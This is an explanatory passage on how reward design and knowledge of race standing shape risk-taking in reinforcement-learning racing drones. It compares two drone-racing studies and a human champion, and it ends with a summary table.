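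Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two drones against each other and gave each one the other's position and velocity. A drone earned 10 for passing a gate while leading and 5 for passing it while behind. It earned another 50 for completing a lap only if it was in the lead. A crash subtracted 2 from its reward and ended the run, and sharp turning commands carried a small penalty.

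This reward is much larger for first place but still positive for second, so a trailing drone has something to lose. If it is behind with one gate left in its final lap, it earns 5 by flying safely. Trying to overtake earns it 60 if it succeeds and loses it 2 if it crashes, so the attempt has the higher expected reward when its chance of success is above 11 per cent. With two more laps to fly on a six-gate track, and no further changes of position, the required chance rises to 24 per cent, because a crash also forfeits the rewards from later gates.

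Pasumarti and colleagues compared one drone's flight against a live rival with its flight after the rival had crashed. Its mean speed fell from 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second, its top speed from 9.9 to 8.7, and its speed at the final gate from 8.3 to 5.4. They call this risk-averse, since the rewards for leading are guaranteed once the rival is out. Part of the slowdown may instead come from the penalty on turning commands, which gentler flying reduces.

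This is the clearest measurement of a trained agent becoming more careful because it is ahead, but it includes no matching test of a drone that has fallen behind. The caution was also unreliable. In real races against a differently trained opponent that flew erratically, the drone crashed twice while holding a clear lead.

### The champion who fell behind

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced their drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. Flying alone, Schaepper completed all ten of his three-lap trials. In five one-on-one races, he completed 53 per cent of the course on average, while the learned policy completed every race. In four races against three drones at once, he completed 58 per cent of the course on average and the drones completed 92 per cent.

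Schaepper was usually trailing, and Geles and colleagues report that he tried increasingly aggressive manoeuvres to catch up, often hitting a gate or losing control. His best first lap in the one-on-one races took 6.06 seconds, compared with 6.63 when he flew alone, so he was pushing harder from the start. He said that falling behind early often forces human pilots onto riskier lines. Taking those risks was sensible if only winning mattered to him, since he would have lost to a faster drone at his normal pace. But five races by one pilot are a small sample, and a nearby opponent can also cause crashes by distracting a pilot or disturbing the air.

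The learned drones kept the same safety margins whether they were leading or trailing. Their reward makes this unsurprising. At each step it was

$$r = (d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{now}}) - 0.005\,\lVert\omega\rVert - r_{\text{prox}} + 0.01\,\frac{N - \text{rank} + 1}{N},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the next gate in metres, $\omega$ the drone's rate of rotation, $r_{\text{prox}}$ a penalty for flying too close to another drone, and $N$ the number of drones. A crash usually ended the run and cost at least 1, plus an amount that depended on the type of crash and how bad it was.

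Three laps of the 75-metre track earn a drone a reward of roughly 225 for progress. In a four-drone race, the leader also earns 0.01 per step for its rank and the last drone 0.0025. Over 16 seconds at 50 steps a second, leading throughout earns only 6 more than being last throughout. Halfway through the race, a drone in last place would gain about 3 by taking the lead and holding it to the finish, and would lose more than 110 by crashing, so taking the lead is worth less than a 3 per cent extra risk of crashing. Geles and colleagues attribute the drones' steady behaviour to training against varied opponents. That training did cut collisions, but the reward already gave the drones almost no reason to gamble.

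In 64,000 four-drone races simulated by Geles and colleagues, policies trained alone, which ignored other drones, won more often than any other kind but crashed in most of their races. Policies trained against a varied pool of opponents finished far more reliably and rarely came last. Geles and colleagues remark that when only first place counts, the faster policy's extra wins may outweigh its crashes. Someone who picked a policy by its number of wins would pick the reckless one, even though its recklessness has nothing to do with being behind.

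### Reward and standing together

| Competitor | Main reward | Knows its standing | When ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go programs trained on results | Win or lose | Yes, by estimate | Gives away points | Plays badly against weaker opponents; does better than a score-chaser against equals |
| Swift | Progress | No | Same pace | Same pace |
| Pasumarti and colleagues' drone | Gates and laps, worth more in front | Yes | Slows once the rival has crashed | Not measured |
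| Geles and colleagues' drones | Progress, with a tiny bonus for rank | Yes | Steady margins | Steady margins |
| Human champions | Presumably winning | Yes | Can slow down | Schaepper took more risks and crashed more |

Both teams that trained drones by racing them against each other gave the drones their rivals' positions, but only the drones with a large reward for leading flew differently depending on their standing in the race. The projects used different drones, tracks and training opponents, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the theory that knowing the score matters only to an agent whose reward depends on it.

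The slower drone is direct evidence that a trained agent can become more careful when ahead. The evidence for more risk-taking when behind is weaker, since it comes from one human pilot and, less directly, from SAI's games against itself. The handicap games complicate this, because a program can have every incentive to gamble and still gamble badly, either because its search can't rank the moves or because it has misjudged how far behind it is.
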